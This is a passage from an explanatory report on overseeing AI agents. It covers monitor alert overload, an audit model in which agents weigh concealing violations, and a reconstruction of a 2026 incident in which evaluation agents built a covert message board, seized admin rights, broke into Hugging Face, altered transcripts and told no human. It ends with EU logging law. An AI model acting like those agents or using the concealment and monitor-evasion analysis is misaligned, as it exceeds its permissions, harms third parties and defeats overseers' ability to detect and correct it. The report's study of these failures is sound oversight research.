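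More alerts can also mean less attention for each one. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the situation with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones among the false positives. If a monitor checked 20 million trajectories in five months and wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to review about 1,300 false alarms a day. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a theoretical model of a regulator. They find that when people must review what an AI system flags and have little spare capacity, better detection can cause congestion instead of deterring violations. The false-positive rate then matters as much as the number of violations found.

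### Whether a model's review is the organisation's

If a model reads every transcript and people read almost none, it is debatable whether the organisation has observed what its agents did. One can argue that it has, because OpenAI chose the monitor, relies on it and cites its coverage as a form of oversight, so it would be odd for the company to say that it had seen nothing. But if a model's reading were enough, an organisation with full monitoring would have observed everything its agents did, including actions that the monitor misjudged and no employee heard of. Knowing that the company "saw" an action would then not help us judge whether anyone could have responded.

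It is more useful to treat the monitor as a separate party and ask what it could do with the information it received. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, sends each tool call through an automated check that can block it. For preventing harm, this check serves the same function as a human approver. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. It allowed only six that a tester had refused, and 110 got past both. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

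A monitor that only writes a score can't prevent anything unless the score reaches someone with the authority to act. Until then, the organisation can look up the action, but nobody in it has received the score. Even if the monitor sends an alert to an engineer, the engineer may overlook it as easily as the supervisor overlooked the address. A log should therefore record the monitor's score, who received the alert and how they responded as separate events.

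Outsiders also have to take much of this monitoring on trust. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, starting with whether the monitors cover all internal uses. OpenAI's 99.9% figure is the kind of claim these evaluators would check.

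### Random audits when agents can conceal

People can read only a small sample of what agents do, so it also matters how the chance of being checked affects the agents' behaviour. Gans and Holden (2026) study this in an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* An agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and if it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal. The agent's provider sets its training objective, including the penalty for a violation that an audit detects, and commits in advance to auditing at random. The agent understands these rules and the odds of an audit.

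In simplified notation, let *g* be what the agent gains from the violation compared with the authorised action, *k* the cost of concealing it, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit still detects the violation, and *S* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

*g* − *k* − *p* · *d* · *S* > 0

To deter the agent, the provider must make *p* at least (*g* − *k*) / (*d* · *S*) for every degree of concealment the agent could choose.

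Suppose, with invented numbers, that the violation gains the agent 10 and the authorised action gains it 0. An audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. Concealing the violation lowers the chance of detection to 10% but subtracts 4 from the agent's payoff.

| Audit probability | Penalty | Open violation is worth | Concealed violation is worth | The agent chooses | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
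| 25% | 20 | 6 | 5.5 | Open violation | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 5 | Concealed violation | 5% |
| 7% | 1,000 | −46 | −1 | Authorised action | No violation |

Doubling the audit rate from 25% to 50% reduces the chance of catching this agent from 20% to 5%, because the agent now does better by concealing the violation. The same change would deter an agent that stood to gain only 4.5. More frequent audits can prevent some violations while making the rest harder to find, and a drop in detected violations does not show which has happened.

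The third row shows how rare audits can work. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of AI agent if the penalty is large enough, evidence of the violation survives concealment, and the agent can't find out in advance whether an audit will take place. The provider can make the penalty as large as necessary because it writes the penalty into the training objective. The law can't do this with people, since offenders can lose only what they have.

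This result requires durable evidence. If the agent in the example could erase all evidence by giving up 4 of its payoff, *d* would be zero and the concealed violation would always be worth 6, even with constant audits and however large the penalty. The provider would have to make the evidence harder to erase, make concealment lower the payoff by more than 10, or reduce the gain from breaking the rule. It could reduce the gain by giving the agent credit for stopping. Suppose a task has no permitted solution, and the agent earns nothing for stopping and can lose only the reward for the task. An unauthorised attempt that doesn't itself lower the agent's payoff is then never worse for the agent than giving up.

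The probability *d* also depends on whether auditors recognise the evidence they read. The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If auditors recognised a surviving trace at that rate, the provider would need about six times as many audits to deter an open violation as it would if they recognised one 80% of the time. More audits or a larger penalty can compensate when auditors overlook evidence, but not when the evidence no longer exists.

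All of this is theory from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions. Agents may also conceal less than their model assumes. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested AI models that had to recommend suppliers under a rule requiring certification. In 96.0% of 6,743 violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. In the other 4.0%, someone reading the reasoning would see no sign of a conflict. The two models with the highest shares of these silent violations were among the four most compliant. The test did not measure whether agents would hide a violation to avoid a penalty.

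### When a searchable record is enough

If evidence survives, people generally don't need to have seen each action to reconstruct a known incident, because they can search the record later. If Mr Hall complains, the retailer can search for his address and find the email, the shared file and the lookup with the wrong digit, even if nobody was watching at 09:57. A search can also establish how often the same error has occurred, and in Gans and Holden's model, audits deter violations even though they happen afterwards.

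A later search can't prevent an irreversible action, such as sending Ms Price another customer's address. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that overriding an agent may be impossible once it has taken a consequential and irreversible action. A search also can't satisfy a rule that a person must approve an email before it goes out.

Discovering a problem is harder, because people search only when they suspect one, and nobody at the retailer had a reason to look until Ms Price complained. The retailer could automatically search every hour for emails that contain another customer's address. That would work well for this one error, but the search would then be a monitor, and somebody would have to read its results.

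Even a known incident can leave more evidence than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do much of the reading and was still unsure whether the models' accounts were accurate.

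A person who finds the right entries also has to work out why the agents acted as they did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, even if each log is easy to read. The retailer's auditor could find Mr Hall's address in the mail agent's transcript within seconds, but would have to read the records agent's transcript as well to learn why it was there.

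## Who knew what, and when, in the agent incidents of 2026?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some OpenAI staff had already seen part of what the agents were doing, the first of them about six weeks earlier. Two reports published on 26 August make it possible to reconstruct most of who knew what. OpenAI's technical report covers what its staff saw and did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers the agents.

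METR's report is more independent than OpenAI's. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But OpenAI supplied the data, could remove non-public information from METR's text, and kept its own response to the incident outside the scope of METR's report. What is known about the people at OpenAI therefore comes from the company's own account.

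### A message board that OpenAI had not planned

To test how well its models can attack software, OpenAI runs them as agents in isolated environments. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, and many runs shared one account there. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

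| Date in 2026 | Event | People who knew of it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note | Nobody, as far as is known |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who link it to the board |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the store | Incident responders, while their leaders remain unaware of the board |
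| 7 July | The cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents set up new boards | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
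| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

When the new board began depends on whether test entries count as messages. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR dates the founding of what became the main board to about 23:00. Both are probably right, because according to METR the founding agent first made test entries and posted a request for help only seven hours later.

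### What OpenAI's staff saw

The internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May, but OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told. The team saw only part of the activity, since agents in separate runs had already been leaving notes for two weeks.

On 27 June, the on-call staff investigated the alert and traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. They recognised that agents were using the store as an improvised message board. They then advised that the run need not stop, so they probably did not understand what the agents' behaviour could lead to.

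Their decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked that day. An evaluation of hacking skills is likely to set off security alerts even when it goes to plan. The staff also seem not to have known two facts that would have changed how the situation looked. One was the sighting in late May, which would have shown them that the behaviour was a month old and not confined to one evaluation. The other was that agents had obtained administrator rights over the store the evening before, which OpenAI's responders discovered only on 5 July.

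The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders then found the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software, on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time.

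On this wording, the finding of 27 June may never have reached the leaders, or they may have received it in a report that mentioned the board in passing and not taken it in. Better routing would help in the first case, and clearer reports in the second.

OpenAI blocked the flaw it knew about and replaced the store with a fresh copy, but it had no comparable fix for the agents' habit of looking for one another. METR's earliest transcripts start at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Leaders who had known of the first board would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would build a second one.

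Anyone reading the transcripts could have answered that question, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on coding agents, not on research runs like these. The company had access to the agents' reasoning throughout, but no person or automated monitor appears to have read it in time.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

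Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had noticed the intrusion, stopped it and understood much of how it worked, but did not learn until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's.

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the same account and the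 network name of OpenAI's package store.

Hugging Face and OpenAI together had something close to what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder but had not linked them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had complete transcripts of those agents but did not know that they had broken into anything. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first came across the network name. If it was before 17 July, the two companies could have identified the agents that day by comparing their evidence. A customer's question about its own data would not have prompted them to do so.

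METR found that even earlier, on 10 July, an automated filter at Hugging Face refused some of the agents' requests as coming from bots, because they came from an OpenAI server. Such a filter receives the requests it blocks but does not investigate why an AI company's server is sending them, and there is no sign that a person at Hugging Face saw the refusals at the time.

Hugging Face's records also show how much of an action its target can see. According to Fortune (2026), the company counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which failed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog post by skybrian, quotes the company's account, in which the recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The account also says the intruder was inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. Counting back from the last action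 puts the entry in the early hours of 11 July, which agrees with OpenAI's dates, so the actions of the first two days were probably preparation. The record is good evidence of what happened and when, but the quoted account describes a single agent driven by several OpenAI models, while METR counted about 700 agents.

The four stages of observing describe the parties' positions as follows:

| Party | The message boards | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
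|---|---|---|
| Agents on the boards | Understanding, as their messages and reasoning show | Understanding, for many of those that took part |
| OpenAI's internal team, late May | Notice | Had not happened yet |
| OpenAI's on-call staff, 27 June | Understanding of what the agents were doing, but probably not of the danger | Had not happened yet |
| OpenAI's incident leaders, 5 and 6 July | Access, with delivery uncertain | Had not happened yet |
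| OpenAI's security staff, 11 to 19 July | Access to the new boards, through the transcripts | Access through the transcripts, and delivery of the public notice on or soon after 16 July |
| Hugging Face, 13 to 19 July | None, as far as is known | Understanding of the intrusion, but not of whose agents had carried it out |
| OpenAI's responders, 20 July | Understanding | Understanding |

The row for 11 to 19 July has two entries for the intrusion because OpenAI had two unconnected sources of information about it. Its staff had read that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face, and its computers held the transcripts of that attack. Staff could therefore know about the attack without knowing that OpenAI's own agents had caused it.

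### Agents that saw the attack and told nobody

The agents themselves were the earliest and best-informed observers. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a real account owner. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the first agent dropped the plan.

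METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one. A few turned to the message board as if it were the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted an urgent call for containment, but addressed it to the other agents.

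An agent's knowledge therefore shouldn't be counted as its operator's. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and as far as METR could tell, none of them messaged a member of staff about it. If OpenAI had given the agents a simple way to report to a person, a few might have used it, but so few even considered reporting that such a channel would probably not have been enough.

### How the investigators worked out which agents took part

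METR's main sources were the transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The copy came from a part of the store with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these began with the prefix the agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of larger files. After reassembling what they could, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus thousands more they could not classify with confidence. The figure of more than 70,000 messages and files comes from this count.

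The board alone was not enough to establish who had observed what, because the agents shared an account and signed their messages with made-up names. The investigators therefore traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. This method works only if the transcripts are nearly complete, so the investigators tested that separately.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 messages the investigators drew at random from the board, 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could trace only three of these to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI traced six after a more thorough search, and a larger test indicated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A report based on these transcripts would have missed most of what the agents did.

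OpenAI then did a simpler search for any ExploitGym run in the relevant week whose transcript mentioned the board's location. This found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought METR's total to about 1,300. The investigators then took a new random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact step at which an agent had written the message for 93 of them, and probably identified the agent for six more. Searching for contact with the board worked much better than searching for known steps of the attack, because an agent can see and help with an attack without taking any of the steps investigators thought to search for.

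The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example in a reply from a website. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the tests came disproportionately from stretches with many clock readings. Near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate can be hours off, and the worst error in the tests was about nine hours.

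With these times, METR could date when each agent first encountered the board, first wrote to it, and first joined the attack. The first date is evidence of delivery. The second is good evidence of notice, particularly if the agent was answering another's message. The agents' written reasoning was often stronger evidence. One wrote on finding the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In a separate analysis of the messages that mattered most, METR counted a message as read only if the agent had also responded to it non-trivially, which is close to the definition of notice for a model.

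Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, not counting files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure of 700 is based on a broad definition, which includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials, and some that helped briefly and moved on. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Most of the other 500 had therefore probably stopped running before the attack started or arrived when it was nearly over, rather than watching and declining to take part.

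### What the investigation could not establish

Some of the record is missing. OpenAI estimates the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the store, and agents also passed some files through outside services. Most transcripts lack a little activity, partly because an agent's environment was sometimes reset to an earlier state. METR believes it has slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

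A reset also erased the agent's own memory of the lost period. Two messages in the sample of 100 came from one agent that had been reset, and in its later reasoning it puzzled over messages it had written but did not remember sending. The board proves that the agent wrote them, but its transcript no longer shows the agent writing them. An auditor who had only the transcript would wrongly conclude that the agent had never sent them.

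METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These alterations were small and obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledges that a good enough alteration would be undetectable. OpenAI, by contrast, states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may have had different logs in mind, but the best way to settle the question would be a second record that the agents could not reach.

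Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained far-reaching control over the systems that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and it considers a significant change unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

The investigation's scope is a more serious limit on establishing who knew what. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR received only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the store. OpenAI told the investigators that the replacement had erased the earlier messages, but its own report says it preserved the old store's data. Both statements can be true if the new copy started empty while the old data remained on a disk. In that case, a record of the first board may still exist, and it would cover the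 weeks in which OpenAI's staff saw the board and did not stop it.

METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies from the model but is not confident that it would have recognised one.

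These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes mainly from counting and reassembling entries, and the random samples support the claim that most authors are in the data. The number of attackers depends on a model's judgement of each transcript. The finding that no agent alerted a human depends on the same model recognising every attempt, so METR may have missed one. However, a report that reached OpenAI's staff would probably have come up in the company's investigation.

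Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. OpenAI allowed METR to print at most thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that other researchers could study them. Researchers could use the traces to check the count of participants, but they would need emails, incident tickets and people's memories to learn what OpenAI's leaders had been told on 5 July.

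### The Medicare portal and the UK evaluation

Delays can also build up after somebody has discovered an incident. In a case involving an AI agent and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the agent's action took place on 18 June 2026, its discovery followed in August, and notice was given only on 10 September. The table compares these intervals with those at Hugging Face and OpenAI:

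| Case | From action to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, discovered by Hugging Face | At most about two and a half days | About three days, to the public |
| The same intrusion, connected by OpenAI with its agents | Nine days | Same day to Hugging Face, one day to the public |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |

The ranges for Medicare are wide because the discovery can be dated only to a month. The two intervals need different explanations. Before August, there may have been no record of the action, or there may have been one that nobody had read. After the discovery, somebody knew of the action. A missing record could still explain some of the wait if the investigators needed time to work out what the agent had done. For the rest of the wait, somebody had the information but had not passed it on.

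The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a much shorter delay in one of its own evaluations. It contained unauthorised behaviour by agents within an hour of detecting it, though that hour does not include any time the agents had been active before then. METR refers to the institute's incident report when it notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

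The choice of starting point matters even more for OpenAI. Its security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. But an earlier alert had detected the agents' use of a message board on 27 June, 22 days before OpenAI stopped the evaluations for good. An operator that reports only the time from its last alert to containment can look quick even if it ignored an earlier one.

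### Missing records and undelivered ones

For each delay in the OpenAI case, one can ask whether a record existed at the time and why it did not lead to a response:

| Delay | Length | Record at the time | Why it did not help sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first note until staff saw the board | About two weeks | The notes and the transcripts | Monitoring concentrated on coding agents |
| From that sighting until the alert of 27 June | About a month | The internal team's observation | Unknown, since OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
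| From the alert until OpenAI took the store offline | Eight days | The on-call staff's finding | The staff advised against stopping the run |
| From the break-in until OpenAI recognised its agents | Nine days | OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's evidence | Neither company had connected the two |
| From that recognition until METR's report | 37 days | Incomplete transcripts without times for single actions | The investigators had to rebuild the times and ask for more data |

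Only the last delay was partly due to missing records. In the first four, evidence that could have shortened the delay existed but did not reach anyone who both understood it and could act on it. More detailed logging would have helped METR in August, but it would probably have made little difference to the on-call staff in June, who had already found the message board.

This conclusion should be treated with caution because it relies on OpenAI's description of what its staff knew, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. It also relies on hindsight, since the useful alert is easy to pick out once we know what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter statement from the same day, describes agents' communication through unauthorised channels as part of the incident, but on 27 June the same behaviour may have looked like an oddity in a test.

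OpenAI's planned changes mostly concern who receives information and what they must do with it. The company is extending its monitoring to all research runs in which a model has tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It is also writing down who may decide to stop a run and which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, although the company developed the monitoring knowing what it should have caught. But on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. A new rule for the most severe alerts is therefore more important than getting a warning sooner. Staff who receive such an alert are expected to pause the activity unless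 they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the staff had established that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to stop the run if the alert had been classed as most severe.

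## What does the law require to be recorded, and whose knowledge counts?

OpenAI wrote its new escalation rules and can change them. Companies that run agents may also have legal duties to keep logs and report incidents, and some deadlines start only when a company "becomes aware" of what happened. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act as the most explicit legal rule on logging. The Act contains little on when a company counts as aware, so courts will probably have to use older law about employees, companies and electronic messages.

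### What Article 12 requires

The Act's logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). The retailer's customer-service agents would probably belong to neither group, so the Act would not require the retailer to log the lookup of Mr Hall's order. But if the retailer used agents to decide which customers may pay in instalments, that system would probably count as high-risk.

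*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The log would therefore have to show that an engineer had read a transcript only if that event was relevant to one of these purposes.

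There is a list for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. For these systems, Article 12(3) requires the log to contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

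This appears to be the only rule in the Act that requires an operating log to name the people who verified a result. The articles on keeping logs have no similar requirement. Article 26(2) requires a company to assign human oversight to competent people, but not to log who they were in each case. The closest parallel is Annex IV, which requires the people responsible for a test report to sign and date it. That report is part of the technical documentation and does not cover results in daily use.

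Even Article 12(3) requires the log to name only the people who verified a result. A log that named two police officers would meet this requirement whether they had compared the faces carefully or clicked "confirm" immediately. It would not have to name a third officer who saw the match on a colleague's screen.

Some lawyers and researchers read the general rule more broadly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly advises companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and that they need a named reviewer and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.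 The advice is sensible, but Article 12 does not clearly require it outside biometric identification.

### Six months of logs, but not yet

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. If the retailer built its own credit system, it would be both. The company that supplied the system's language model would not become the system's provider just by doing so.

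Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may require a different period. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would fall well short of the six-month minimum.

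Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. The retailer would have to keep the log from its own harness, but not the copy on a model provider's servers or the records of an outside agent. An auditor might therefore be unable to reconstruct the run even if every company had kept the logs it was responsible for.

None of this applies yet. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligation to record events, though Du and Chen write that it is already in force. The law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives delays with standards and national authorities as reasons.

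| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it can log events | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 19 | Providers keep the logs | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs | The same dates |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists it as applying from August 2026. However, the duty to report incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also still exempts most systems that are on the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, hardly any company has to report an incident under Article 73 today, though a regulator may disagree.

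### Deadlines that depend on awareness

Once the duty applies, the time limits depend on what the company knows. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days at most. Those 15 days start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries. A provider that does not have all the facts may send an incomplete report and add to it later.

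The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these rules as requiring reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One misdirected address would not qualify. The draft lists a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods as an example of a reportable breach.

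Suppose the retailer's credit agents do this. Each rejection looks ordinary in its own transcript, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of them. An automated monitor flags the pattern on 1 March, and an employee reads the alert on 1 May. If the retailer became aware in March, the 15-day deadline passed before any person knew of the problem. If it became aware in May, a company can postpone its deadline by not reading its alerts. Article 73 does not specify whether awareness requires a person, or which person in a company counts.

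EU data-protection guidance is more specific. A company has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The board also allows a short investigation after the company is first told of a possible breach. This suggests that an unread line in the retailer's transcripts would not start the 72 hours. But the board also expects companies to have measures for detecting breaches, so a company cannot safely rely on not having looked.

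After an incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has informed the authorities. Under the draft guidance, changes to log files are one sign of such an alteration if they make it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events. A company would therefore be wise to stop automatically deleting logs as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

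According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Act also passes the provider's duties to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. To show whose duty it was, both companies would need a record of when the deployer's message arrived and whether the provider replied.

### Agents from several providers

The Act works best when one company builds a system and another uses it. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan, then a law student, describes a case that fits less well. Company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls one from company Z, and their interaction causes harm. No person chose this combination of agents, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know which others took part.

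Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, tools and services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. If the retailer's credit system always consulted the same outside agent, the agreement could include access to that agent's logs. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that the orchestrator finds and uses during a run, because the two companies may never have heard of each other.

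Article 12 requires logs for "the system", but does not define where the system ends if an agent delegates part of its work to another company's agent. No article on logging requires a common identifier or an entry for each handoff. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, while national authorities supervise most others, so a single incident could involve two authorities. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that certification bodies use to describe their expertise, but attaches no logging rule to it.

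California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law does not determine how several such defendants share the blame. It also doesn't stop a company from arguing that it didn't know what its agents were doing.

Srinivasan proposes that every handoff leave a log entry recording the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. Lawmakers could then divide liability by fault, hold each company liable for the whole loss, or presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The log would be useful under any of these rules, since even a company that has to pay the whole loss will want to recover part of it from the others. But the entry has no field for who else received the output,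 so it would be better evidence of fault than of who observed the action.

### Standards and official guidance

Technical standards may supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. A company that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the rules in the Act that the standard covers. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that went to national standards bodies as a draft in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a European version. Following a draft does not give a company this presumption, though it may be good practice.

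Other work concerns which agent acted and on whose behalf:

| Source | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | An initiative on agent standards since February 2026, with a concept paper on identity and authorisation | Ways to adapt existing login and permission standards to agents |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | An Internet-Draft, which is not a standard and expires after six months unless renewed | A proposed common format for agents' audit records |
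| China's national standards committee TC28 | Standards in development | Common identifiers, registration and authentication for agents |
| Singapore's government | A published framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Identity management that covers agents as well as people |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Expert guidance with no legal force | A division of logging tasks between companies |

The IETF also has a finished standard that helps with attribution by letting software sign web requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing requests this way, so a website can check that a request came from the agent, though the signature is evidence only of origin.

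The Singapore Consensus comes closest to describing the record an auditor would need. It recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information. It also recommends that users be able to inspect what an agent did for them, and that companies deploying agents protect the logs and set up alerts. In a multi-agent system, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the records coherent.

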